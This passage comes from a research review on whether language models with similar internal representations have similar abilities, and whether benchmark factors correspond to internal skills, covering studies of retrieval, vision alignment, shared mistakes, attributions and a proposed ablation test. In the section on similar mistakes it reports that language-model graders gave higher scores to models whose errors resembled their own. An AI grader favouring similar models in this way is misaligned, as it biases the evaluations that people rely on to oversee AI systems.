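bits about each fact. Chen and colleagues trained very small networks to see this limit in action. They estimated that a state of 64 numbers held about 25 bits in practice. Storing 128 facts of 8 bits each takes 1,024 bits, so the state had room for about 0.2 bits per fact. The network got 99.4% of the answers wrong, no better than guessing. When they gave it one attention layer that could look back over the whole text, and trained it long enough, the errors practically disappeared.

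The public models represented text in similar ways despite these differences in retrieval. On 1,024 text snippets, neighbour overlap between families grew with model size and reached 0.7, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. Chen and colleagues correlated this overlap with the gap in retrieval accuracy across 74 pairs. The correlation was +0.48, and +0.30 after they controlled for size, whereas it should be negative if similar representations went with similar abilities.

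The positive sign probably reflects model size, rather than similarity making abilities diverge. Small models are less similar, and they retrieve almost nothing, so the gaps between them are small. Large models are more similar, and Pythia can outperform the other families only at large sizes. A simple correction for size may not fully remove this effect. The pairs also share many models. The three family pairings contain 30, 24 and 20 pairs, which is what families of six, five and four models would produce, for a total of only 15 models.

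Pairs of models with high similarity and a large gap in ability do exist, which is enough to refute the claim that similar representations guarantee similar abilities. But the counterexample involves one particular ability, which depends on access to exact words from much earlier in the text, and there is no reason to expect neighbour overlap on snippets of text to reflect that. The result is less relevant to a score matrix that contains only transformers. It may matter more as designs become more varied, since 61 of the 140 released architectures that Chen and colleagues surveyed combine recurrent layers with full attention.

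Chen and colleagues also found a result that resembles Usama and Chang's for untrained models. In small networks that combine both kinds of layer, CKA between the two kinds was 0.993 before training but only 0.13 to 0.33 in the networks that had learned to retrieve facts. Chen and colleagues had expected the two kinds to become more alike with learning, but at least in these networks, success came with the two kinds taking on different roles.

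### Benchmark scores and alignment with vision models

More studies have tested whether stronger language models align better with vision models. A trend in that direction was the original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, but it is only indirect evidence on whether similar representations go with similar capabilities, because it doesn't compare language models with each other.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, checked whether the original trend holds for newer models. They kept the original setup, with neighbour overlap on 1,024 captioned images, and extended it to 55 language models. They took the line that relates benchmark scores to alignment in the original models and used it to predict the alignment of models that beat the strongest of them on at least one benchmark. The quality of the predictions is

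$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a new model's alignment, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the new models' average. A value of 1 is perfect. A negative value means that the line does worse than guessing the average for every new model.

$R^2$ was 0.30 for HellaSwag and 0.49 for next-token prediction on Wikipedia text, so the trend partly continued. For ARC, GSM8K, MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and LogiQA2 (logical reasoning), it was between −1.75 and −0.58. On these benchmarks, the newer models scored higher without the predicted increase in similarity to the vision model. Excluding models with instruction tuning or other later training made the predictions even worse.

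Koepke and colleagues also enlarged the collection from 1,024 to a million captioned images, which makes overlap among the ten nearest neighbours a test of finer distinctions. At that scale, stronger language models no longer aligned noticeably better. The trend returned when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of inputs, about the same share as ten out of 1,024, so the original trend concerns broad categories.

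Herbst and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion. They correlated the benchmark scores of 21 language models with their alignment to a newer vision model, using several sets of captions:

| Captions | Benchmark | Correlation with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| WIT: short and noisy, from Wikipedia | MMLU | 0.46 |
| CC3M: short and machine-written | MMLU | 0.26 (not significant) |
| DOCCI: long and detailed, written by people | MMLU | 0.66 |
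| DOCCI, shortened to about 10% | MMLU | 0.59 |
| DOCCI | ARC | 0.73 |
| DOCCI | GSM8K | not significant |

They attribute the disagreement with Koepke and colleagues to caption quality. If a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, a better language model can't recover the missing information. Caption length is not the main factor, because the correlation held when a language model condensed the detailed captions to a tenth of their length.

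Caption quality may well matter, but the two papers also address different statistical questions. Alignment can correlate strongly with capability even if the trend levels off among the strongest models. Suppose that alignment rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.20 as accuracy goes from 30% to 70%, then stays at 0.20 for models at 80% and 90%. With one model at every ten points, accuracy and alignment correlate at 0.95 over the whole range, but a line fitted to the models up to 70% would predict an alignment of 0.25 at 90%. Something like this seems to have happened on the Wikipedia captions, where Herbst and colleagues find a significant correlation with MMLU and Koepke and colleagues find that the earlier trend line no longer fits.

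The role of captions is also less certain than it appears from the table. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value from 0.03 to 0.74, and a correlation of 0.66 with one from 0.32 to 0.85. The collections also contain different images, so the difference between the correlations may not be due to the captions.

Neither paper finds that alignment correlates with GSM8K scores among current models. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC depend on knowledge of the world, which pictures also contain, while arithmetic does not depend on it. Larger models tend to know more, so size might explain the correlations with MMLU and ARC, although it should then have produced a correlation with GSM8K too. If Herbst and colleagues are right, alignment with vision would be related to a knowledge factor but would give researchers little information about a mathematical one.

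Both papers found far more agreement between language models than between language and vision. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models on captions of images from the same class, such as many pictures of one breed of dog. The relative distances between these captions were almost the same in each model, with an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98 even across families. This is much higher than Wu and Khosla's average of 0.53, which came from varied web sentences and included encoders such as BERT. Models from different families presumably differ in their benchmark scores, and if so, the differences must come from something that hardly affects the relative distances between captions.

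### Equal scores, different activations

Another approach is to look for internal differences between models of equal ability. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It reports each model's lowest uncertainty about the next token and two measures of how many dimensions its activations occupy. One of these, the participation ratio, is the effective number of dimensions divided by the largest number possible. It is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and close to 0 if they vary along only a few. CKA's chance level also depends on the effective number of dimensions.

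Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B have similar scores on BIG-Bench Hard, but Mistral's activations are spread over many more dimensions. Llama-3B and Llama-8B are only 0.2 points apart on an instruction-following test, yet the smaller model is less confident and its activations are more spread out. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that models with equal scores can use different internal strategies.

The measurements don't establish that similar representations go with similar capabilities. If one model has two uncorrelated columns $(a, b)$ of equal variance and another has $(10a, b)$, their participation ratios are 1 and 0.51, but both contain the same information, and a later layer could use either equally well. Two models can also have the same participation ratio and represent completely different things.

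Chakraborty and colleagues also correlated the three measures with scores on three benchmarks. Stronger models tended to be more confident and to have more compact activations. Only one of the nine correlations was significant, but seven were between −0.65 and −0.75, and with eight models a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to be significant. This looks more like a moderate relationship in a tiny sample than no relationship. It may also come from model size, since uncertainty fell as parameter count rose (r = −0.85).

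### Similar mistakes

Accuracy is a crude measure of ability, and models might resemble each other more in which mistakes they make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of this functional similarity for multiple-choice questions, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

The adjustment is necessary because accurate models agree a lot by default. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions. For each question, Goel and colleagues take the probabilities that the two models assign to the options and compute how likely the models are to pick the same one. The average over all questions is the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$. If the models give the right option average probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and every question has $m$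 options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{m-1}$$

and the final score is

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If two models each give the correct answer to four-option questions an average probability of 0.6, their chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41. An observed agreement of 0.60 then gives a CAPA of 0.32.

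Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on BIG-Bench Hard. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, as measured by CAPA, even after controlling for accuracy.

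Goel and colleagues did not compare activations, so their results don't show that shared representations cause shared mistakes. If representations converge as models improve, as has been claimed, then similarity in representations and similarity in mistakes both rise with accuracy, and they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated.

The chance level also assumes that unrelated models fail on random questions and pick wrong options at random. In real questions, some wrong options are more plausible than others. A weak model may choose an absurd option, while two strong models may rule those out and choose the same plausible one, even if their internals differ. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because models that give the true answer would all count as making the same error. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions,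 so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

Their preliminary analysis also suggests that a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse. This is compatible with Mamba's poor retrieval in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because multiple-choice questions are usually short and seldom require a model to recover a detail from thousands of tokens earlier. Two models can therefore be functionally similar on one benchmark and very different on another, so a claim about functional similarity has to specify the inputs.

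### Models that interact

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured both representations and behaviour in 276 pairs formed from 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They computed CKA on 1,000 Wikipedia texts and averaged it over all pairs of layers. The two models in each pair then played cooperative games and worked together on creative tasks.

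In one game, a model picks a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and its partner tries to guess the word. Correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pair. In creative tasks, such as writing stories and haiku, more similar pairs produced less novel work. Both associations remained after Potter and colleagues controlled for model size and for the difference in the two models' performance, and debiased CKA gave the same trends.

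This is the best evidence here that internal similarity is related to behaviour, but it has weaknesses. The 276 pairs must include 23 models paired with themselves, since 23 models form only 253 different pairs, and a model might guess its own hints well for reasons that don't extend to other pairs. Some CKA values are also odd. The lowest, 0.106, is between two models from the same family, Gemma-3 4B and 12B. Murphy and Brostow likewise found that Gemma-3 models agreed less with other models than expected, and clipping extreme values raised the agreement between activations in their study. A few extreme activations may therefore make some pairs look less similar than they are.

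Cooperation is also an imperfect measure of ability, since two weak models could understand each other's hints perfectly and two strong models could fail to. The same design with benchmark scores as the outcome would be much closer to a direct test of whether similar representations go with similar capabilities.

The association was strongest for similarity in the early layers. Potter and colleagues suggest that a pair's success depends on whether both models understand words in the same way, which makes sense for a word-guessing game. This result offers less support for a link to a reasoning factor, because the early layers do little of the computation that a maths or science problem requires.

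## Matching factors to what is inside models

The fifth premise is that differences in the strength of shared skills account for models' factor scores. Evidence that models resemble each other can't establish this, however good it is, because factors describe how models differ.

### Common skills in different amounts

Suppose four models have the same two internal skills, A and B. Two benchmarks need only A and two need only B, and apart from a little noise, a model's score on each benchmark equals the strength of the skill it needs. Skill A has strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four models. The factors then depend on how strong B is in each model:

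| Strength of B in the four models | Correlation with A | Factors in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | one |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 | two |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | one, for A only |

In the first row, all four benchmarks rank the models in the same order, so one factor accounts for the differences in their scores. In the second, a model's score on the A benchmarks gives no information about its score on the B benchmarks. In the last row, the models all do equally well on the B benchmarks, so factor analysis has no differences to explain there. In all three cases, interpretability researchers would find the same two skills in every model, and removing skill B would ruin the model's performance on the B benchmarks.

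The general version uses two sets of numbers. Let $a_{is}$ be the strength of skill $s$ in model $i$, and let $d_{js}$ be how much benchmark $j$ depends on that skill. Then

$$x_{ij} = \sum_s d_{js}\,a_{is} + e_{ij}, \qquad \text{Cov}(x) = D\,\Sigma\,D^\top + \Psi$$

where $D$ contains the dependences, $\Sigma$ the variances and covariances of the skills across models, and $\Psi$ the noise variances. $D$ describes how skills produce scores, and models with similar internals might well share it. $\Sigma$ describes the particular collection of models. An analyst who adds ten models with the same $D$ to the table can still change $\Sigma$, and the factors with it. A shared representation can therefore supply common axes for comparing models, but it can't supply the factors, because these depend on how the models are spread along the axes.

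This can make ablation and factor analysis disagree even when both work perfectly. Suppose a fifth benchmark's score is the sum of skills A and B. In the last row of the table, the benchmark would load only on A because B never varies, so an analyst would take it for a pure test of A. But removing B from the third model would cut that model's score on the benchmark from 6 to 3.

Real models can come close to the first row. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) tested small language models on 67 grammatical phenomena at many points during training in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*. Networks with different designs and training data learned the phenomena in a similar order. Two sizes of GPT-2 had the most similar patterns of success when their average accuracy was about equal, with correlations above 0.9. The researchers concluded that learning was roughly one-dimensional,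 so a model's average accuracy is enough to predict which phenomena it has learned.

A factor analysis of such models would probably find one dominant factor, even if the phenomena required dozens of separate mechanisms. But the single dimension is specific to these models and did not extend to 5-gram models, which predict words from counts of short word sequences. A 5-gram model and a neural network with the same average accuracy could succeed on quite different phenomena, so a table with many models of both kinds would probably need another factor.

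### Measurement invariance

Psychologists meet a related problem when they give the same test to two groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. Before they compare the groups, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in both. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

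where $x$ stands for the test scores, $w$ for the amount of the trait and $v$ for the group. Two people with the same amount of the trait must have the same chance of every score, whichever group they belong to.

In a factor model, this implies that the loadings are the same in every group. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, also describes a weaker condition called metric invariance, which requires equal loadings but allows baseline scores and noise levels to differ between groups.

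The groups here would be model families. Suppose one developer's training text contained the answers to a maths benchmark. If this raised every model's score by 10 points, metric invariance would still hold, although comparing the family's average score with another family's would be misleading. If it instead let every model in the family recite the answers, scores would no longer rise with mathematical skill. The benchmark's loading would then be close to zero in that family, and a factor score estimated from it would mean something different from one in other families.

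Invariance constrains $D$ but not $\Sigma$. All three collections of models in the table satisfy it, although their factors differ. Because $\Sigma$ can vary, researchers have to test invariance on unstandardised loadings. Suppose a benchmark's score is the strength of A plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Its standardised loading is 0.85 in the four models above, where A has a variance of 1.25, but 0.58 in a family where A has a variance of only 0.25, even though the benchmark depends on A in the same way in both groups.

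Shared internals would be a reason to expect invariance, because models that compute their answers in the same way should turn skill into scores in the same way. Conversely, if the unstandardised loadings differ between Llama and Qwen models, the benchmark probably draws on different skills in the two families. Researchers can draw this inference without access to the weights.

Most of the evidence so far compares language models with people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that loadings estimated from models' answers to a personality test differ substantially from those estimated from human answers. *CogBattery* (2026) gives language models cognitive tasks with human reference data, and two of the tasks correlate at 0.44 across models but only 0.06 across people. These tasks may still measure the same things in both groups, because language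 models differ greatly in size and training, which could raise the correlation through $\Sigma$ even if $D$ is the same.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) raises the same concern about comparisons among language models. Ordinary factor analysis assumes one set of loadings for all respondents, which may be false for models with different architectures, training texts and fine-tuning. The paper suggests mixture factor models, which divide respondents into subgroups with their own loadings. Each subgroup needs enough members to estimate its loadings, so the method is hard to apply to a table as small as Burnell and colleagues', which has only 29 language models.

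### Predicting scores from attributions

A direct test of the fifth premise would measure something inside many models and check whether it predicts their scores. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. It describes 239 open models from 24 families by how much each word of a question affects the model's answer.

They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 200 from each of six benchmarks. For token $t$ of a question $q$ and answer option $o_c$, they computed the attribution

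$$\alpha_t^{(c)} = \big\langle e_t,\ \nabla_{e_t} \log P(o_c \mid q)\big\rangle$$

where $e_t$ is the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The gradient gives the effect of small changes in this vector on the option's log probability, so the product estimates how much the token contributes to the option. They added up the attributions within each word, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable. They then joined all the values into one long vector per model and used a random projection to compress it to 256 numbers.

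A regression on these 256 numbers predicted each model's scores on five benchmarks, with that model left out of the fitting. The rank correlations between predicted and reported scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.89. Four of the five benchmarks had also supplied questions for the attributions, but removing a benchmark's own questions changed its correlation by at most 0.024.

Family relationships between models could explain much of this success. Leaving out one model keeps its relatives in the data, and fine-tuned models often lie close to their base models in this space. For example, the collection contains both Pythia-1.4B and a version trained on the same text with duplicates removed. A regression could predict one model's scores from its closeness to the other, without any information about skills.

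Size could explain much of the rest, since the models range from 0.07 billion to 72 billion parameters. In Kearns's data, parameter count explained 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. ABLE's correlation of 0.85 corresponds to 72% of the variation, so if size mattered as much in this collection, family would have to explain only another 25% to match ABLE. Wang and colleagues do not report a prediction from size and family alone, or a test that leaves out whole families.

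ABLE ranked the models more accurately than two methods based on models' outputs on all six benchmarks in the comparison. But it was also better at detecting whether two models were related, with an accuracy of 87% against 72% and 70%, which may partly explain why it predicts scores better.

ABLE may capture more than ancestry. For example, Llemma-34B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, two mathematics models from different developers, lie near each other on a two-dimensional map of the models. However, such maps distort distances, and Wang and colleagues name only a few cases like this. Models can also be close in this space without having similar ability. In a tree built from the same vectors, Qwen3 is closer to the much older Pythia and BLOOM than to Qwen2.

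Even a successful prediction for a new family would leave the fifth premise open. Benchmarks correlate strongly, so one general factor could produce all five predictions. Attributions show which words matter, but not what the model does with them. For example, two models could rely on the same two numbers in a multiplication problem but multiply them differently.

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) is closer to the premise in one respect, because it measures one specific property in each model. It studies 25 embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search, and measures how many of a text's nearest neighbours stay the same when a matching text, such as its translation, replaces it. Models that keep more neighbours score higher on benchmarks. But an embedding model's vectors are its output, and its benchmarks score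 how well those vectors fit the task, so the property and the score are almost the same thing. In a model that generates text, many layers of computation can lie between a representation and an answer.

### Grouping tasks by their activations

Researchers can also compare two ways of grouping tasks. They can use factor loadings to group benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together across models, and activations to group tasks that one model represents or carries out in similar ways. If factors reflect internal skills, the two groupings should be similar.

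In *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected texts from 337 public datasets for 94 "representation targets", which are abilities and behaviours that benchmarks claim to measure, such as mathematical reasoning and resistance to social bias. For each target, they averaged a model's last-token activations over the texts from each benchmark, then averaged over benchmarks. They clustered the 94 vectors in each of 12 models and compared the clusters with 13 families of targets they had derived from the benchmark literature.

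The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement between two groupings and 1 for identical ones, was only 0.05 to 0.13, though agreement was better than chance in every model. Mathematics, coding and multilingual tasks often formed separate regions, while reasoning, factuality, social and safety tasks mixed.

Some of the mismatch may come from the number of groups, since the best number of clusters ranged from 4 to 15 across models. Even if four equal clusters each combined whole families, the index would be only about 0.4. More importantly, the 13 families are based on researchers' descriptions of their benchmarks rather than on factors, and loadings don't always follow such descriptions. For example, Maimon and colleagues found that clustering and classification tasks load on different factors, although people usually consider them similar. The low index therefore shows that activations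 don't follow human categories, but not whether they follow loadings.

Average activations may also reflect a task's wording more than the skill it needs. Li and colleagues split the benchmarks for each target into two halves and tried to match the halves using activations. They found the right one of 94 targets 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% using counts of words and word pairs and 1.0% using random groups of benchmarks. A grouping based on average activations could therefore agree with the loadings simply because maths problems use similar words and maths scores correlate. Checking whether activations do better than word counts would help test this explanation.

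Averaging three benchmarks on each side instead of one raised matching accuracy from 20.6% to 33.9% for 16 targets with enough benchmarks, compared with 6.25% by chance. Accuracy improved for all 12 models, so a single benchmark is an unreliable measure of how a model represents a task.

### Grouping tasks by the parts they use

Overlap between the neurons that support different tasks is less sensitive to wording, because these neurons contribute to the answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the top-scoring 0.1% of positively contributing neurons for each task. It tabulates the overlap between every pair of tasks in each of six models, then correlates the tables across models to test whether the organisation is consistent.

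Researchers could compare such a table with a table of loadings, but the result might depend on the size of the parts that make up the circuits. Li and Subramani found that coarse circuits overlap far more between tasks than circuits made of neurons. In the Gemma-2 models, one of their methods gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between coarse circuits, and the circuits for a logic task and a task of naming who received an object were identical.

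Analysts should fix the scale before anyone looks at the loadings. If they could choose it afterwards, they could make the overlaps mostly high, which would look like a single general factor, or mostly low, which would look like a separate ability for every benchmark.

### Tasks that improve together during training

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closest to connecting internal similarity with scores that move together. They designed 53 simple tasks, such as pluralizing a word, and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tracked accuracy on these tasks during the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

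Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. The order in which they reached 80% accuracy correlated at 0.81 on average across 45 pairs of models. When the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best accuracy instead of against a fixed threshold, the average correlation was only about 0.5.

They also proposed an "implicit curriculum hypothesis", part of which holds that tasks with similar internal representations have similar learning curves. They gave each task a vector, the average activation at the last token of prompts the model answered correctly (or, for some models, the output of a few important attention heads). They then used the similarity between task vectors to predict the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks from the curves of the other tasks. The paper reports average $R^2$ values of 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

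This $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it ignores errors in the predicted curve's level and steepness. A curve that rises from 50% to 80% could correlate perfectly with one that rises from 10% to 40%. For the largest model, OLMo-2 13B, using only simple tasks for the predictions raised $R^2$ slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but raised the average error from 10 to 24 percentage points. Most accuracies also rise during training, so even unrelated tasks will often have correlated curves. A useful baseline would be to predict each task's curve as the average of the other tasks' curves.

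With all tasks available, the average errors were 7 to 20 points, which suggests that task vectors carry useful information. Some of it probably comes from near-duplicates. For example, one task translates into English and capitalises the result, and a similar task puts the result in lower case.

If each training checkpoint is a row in a score matrix and each task is a column, tasks that improve at the same time would have correlated columns and load on the same factor. The results therefore suggest that, within one training run, internal similarity helps predict which scores rise together.

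The fifth premise, however, is about differences between models. Checkpoints of one model differ mainly in how much training they have had, which tends to make all skills grow together, as in the first row of the table above. Finished models also differ in their data and fine-tuning. If one developer adds a lot of code and another adds more languages, two skills that always develop together during training could differ in relative strength between the finished models.

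Scores can also correlate because one task depends on another. Liu and colleagues found that composite tasks emerged no earlier than their component tasks in 54 of 76 cases. If capitalising a plural requires the ability to form plurals, scores on the two tasks will correlate even though the composite task also needs an additional step.

### Activations in benchmark compression

*Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to shorten benchmarks. For every question, its method, RepCore, records the final-layer activation of each of ten models at the last token of the model's answer. A separate linear map for each model and a small network shared by all of them reduce each activation to 32 numbers. The researchers train both so that these numbers predict whether the answer was correct. RepCore then averages each of the 32 numbers over the ten models, clusters the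 questions by these averages, and keeps one question from each cluster as the short test.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the direction along which the questions varied most correlated at about 0.46 with their difficulty. The activations also separated types of task, with an effect size of about 0.54 (on a scale from 0 to 1) among questions of similar difficulty. The effect size for broader categories of ability was about 0.20. These results suggest that activations from different models can share a space that distinguishes kinds of question as well as difficulty. The correlation with difficulty is unsurprising, because the researchers trained the space to predict correct answers.

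The short tests were only slightly better than randomly chosen questions at ranking other models. With 30 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, estimated and true rankings correlated at 0.870 for the short tests and 0.852 for random questions. The estimates were worse when all ten models came from a single family. The average correlation over five benchmarks was 0.868 with a diverse group and 0.848 or 0.686 with a single family, depending on the family.

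This method doesn't test the fifth premise, even though it uses activations and predicts scores. Zhang and colleagues use activations only to choose which questions to keep. They then estimate a new model's full score from its answers to those questions and the share of the ten original models that got each remaining question right, without examining the new model's activations.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* also links activations to benchmark results, using sparse autoencoder features to break down performance by concept. The paper applies this method to five models and more than a dozen benchmarks. The method can show that a model does badly on questions that activate a certain concept, but not that the model has a weak version of a shared skill.

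### Comparing loadings with internal similarity

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between factor loadings and internal task similarity, though a short search of preprints could easily miss one. The comparison would not be difficult. For $T$ tasks, the loadings give a $T \times T$ table, $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$, of the correlations that the factors imply. This table is the same for every rotation, so researchers wouldn't have to choose one. Activations, task vectors or neuron overlaps give a second $T \times T$ table to compare with the first.

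Researchers could correlate the entries above the diagonals of two tables, one showing how similar the tasks' internal representations are and the other how similar their factor loadings are. They could then compare the result with the correlations they get after shuffling the task names in one table. They would also need a table of how similar the tasks are in wording and answer format, to see whether internal similarity predicts the loadings better than wording and format do.

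A positive result would show that tasks with correlated scores use similar internals, but not that stronger skills cause higher scores, because the comparison doesn't measure the strength of any skill. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, since a skill that every model has in full can make tasks use similar internals without affecting the factor loadings.

### A full test

Testing the fifth premise properly would take five steps.

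To estimate the factors, researchers would need several model families, each in several sizes, and a factor model that accounts for size. They should check that unstandardised loadings agree between families and that the factors don't depend on which families are included. *CogBattery* analyses 54 models from 23 families and finds two dimensions, with or without adjusting for size. But when it resamples the families, the similarity between the new second factor and the original ranges from 0.42 to almost 1, so the second factor is a poor target for interpretability.

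Subtracting each model family's average score controls for the effects of a developer's particular recipe, but it also removes any real difference in skill between families. Researchers could analyse the scores with and without this subtraction. A skill that explains differences within families as well as between them would be much more convincing than one that only separates Llama from Qwen.

Researchers have to identify the skills before comparing them with factor scores, and the skills should meet criteria for sameness across model families. Arithmetic is a good candidate. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) looks for neurons that support arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap between the three sets is greatest at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and falls as the sets grow. That pattern suggests a small shared core, because a large pool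 of general-purpose neurons would make the overlap keep rising. The paper also tests whether the shared neurons are necessary and sufficient for arithmetic.

The drop in accuracy after ablating a skill is a partly circular measure of how strong that skill is in a model. If ablation reduces every model to guessing at 20%, a model that started at 90% loses 70 points and one that started at 40% loses 20, so the loss correlates perfectly with the original score, whatever the skill does. Accuracy on separate arithmetic problems would be no better as a measure, because it is just another benchmark score.

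A better measure would be how reliably the output of each model's arithmetic neurons favours the correct result over nearby wrong ones, on sums that appear in no benchmark. Researchers would have to express this in units that are comparable across models, because the raw size of activations differs.

**Predict factor scores in new families.** Researchers would fit

$$f_i = \beta\,a_i + \gamma \log n_i + \varepsilon_i$$

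on all families but one, where $f_i$ is the factor score of model $i$, $a_i$ the measured strength of the skill and $n_i$ the number of parameters. They would then predict the factor scores of the remaining family and repeat this for every family. The comparison that matters is with a prediction from size alone. If including $a_i$ doesn't reduce the errors, the skill adds nothing to what size already says about the factor.

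**Change one skill.** A correlation between strength and factor score could still come from something else that improves both, such as better training data. So researchers should weaken the skill in one model and observe all the benchmarks. If benchmark $j$ has a standardised loading $\lambda_j$ and a standard deviation of $s_j$ points across models, its score should change by

$$\Delta x_j = \lambda_j\, s_j\, \Delta f$$

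where $\Delta f$ is the change in the factor. Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and standard deviations of 10, 20 and 15 points. Lowering the factor by half a unit should cost the first two benchmarks 4 points each and the third nothing.

The benchmark with no loading is an important control because careless ablation can damage the whole model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that every circuit it found included all of the model's feed-forward blocks. Damage to these shared parts could lower scores on many benchmarks at once and look like a change in a general factor, even though the researchers had weakened no particular skill. Strengthening a skill would also be a useful test, since general damage is unlikely to raise scores.

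The predicted proportions assume that the skill varies independently of the others across models. If skills A and B always rise together, their common factor loads on the benchmarks for both, but weakening A lowers scores only on the benchmarks for A. The factor would then reflect both skills, and researchers would have to weaken both to get the predicted pattern. If the factor came from thousands of small elements, as in Thomson's account of intelligence, changing any one element would hardly affect the factor.

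### Too few independent models

Even a well-designed test would have fewer data points than the number of models suggests. Fine-tuned versions of one base model provide much less information than the same number of unrelated models. If each family has $m$ models and the quantity of interest correlates at $\rho$ within families, the effective number of models is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

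The 239 models in ABLE average about ten per family. If the correlation within families were 0.7, they would provide about as much information as 33 independent models. The true number could be lower because some families are much larger than others and different families can share design features. Yi models, for example, use an architecture like Llama's.

The problem is worse for internal measurements. An analyst can download thousands of benchmark scores, but finding the same skill inside another model family may take months. Most interpretability studies that compare models cover only two to twelve. With six independent families, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, and with 24 it must exceed 0.40. A moderate relationship between skill strength and factor scores could easily go undetected.

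Statistical models of family differences help only partly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* includes a random term for each family, but cautions that the families are a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families. Its uncertainty estimates therefore depend on the statistical model's assumptions and may be too small for a future family with a very different design.

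Outside researchers can include closed models' benchmark scores in a factor analysis, but they can't examine or change the models' activations. If the closed models are the strongest, a study limited to open models covers a narrower range of ability, which tends to weaken correlations.

Zhang and colleagues simulated missing access by hiding the activations of some of their ten models. Hiding a random half of the models lowered the average ranking correlation only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.833. Hiding the half with the most distinctive answers lowered it to 0.805, below the 0.818 for randomly chosen questions. The effect of missing access therefore depends on whether the inaccessible models differ from the accessible ones, which outsiders can check for the models' answers but not for their internals. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of ABLE that deletes words and needs only the probabilities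 of the answers, but only on eight related Llama-2 models.

Training small models specifically for the study would avoid several of these problems. Researchers could vary the amounts of arithmetic and translation in the training text independently, so that the two skills are uncorrelated. They would then know in advance that the scores should show two factors, and could check whether their internal measurements predict each one. The models would also be independent if each started from its own random weights. Small models may lack the more complex skills of interest in large ones, but a method that failed to match factors to skills under these conditions would be unlikely to work on models from a public leaderboard.
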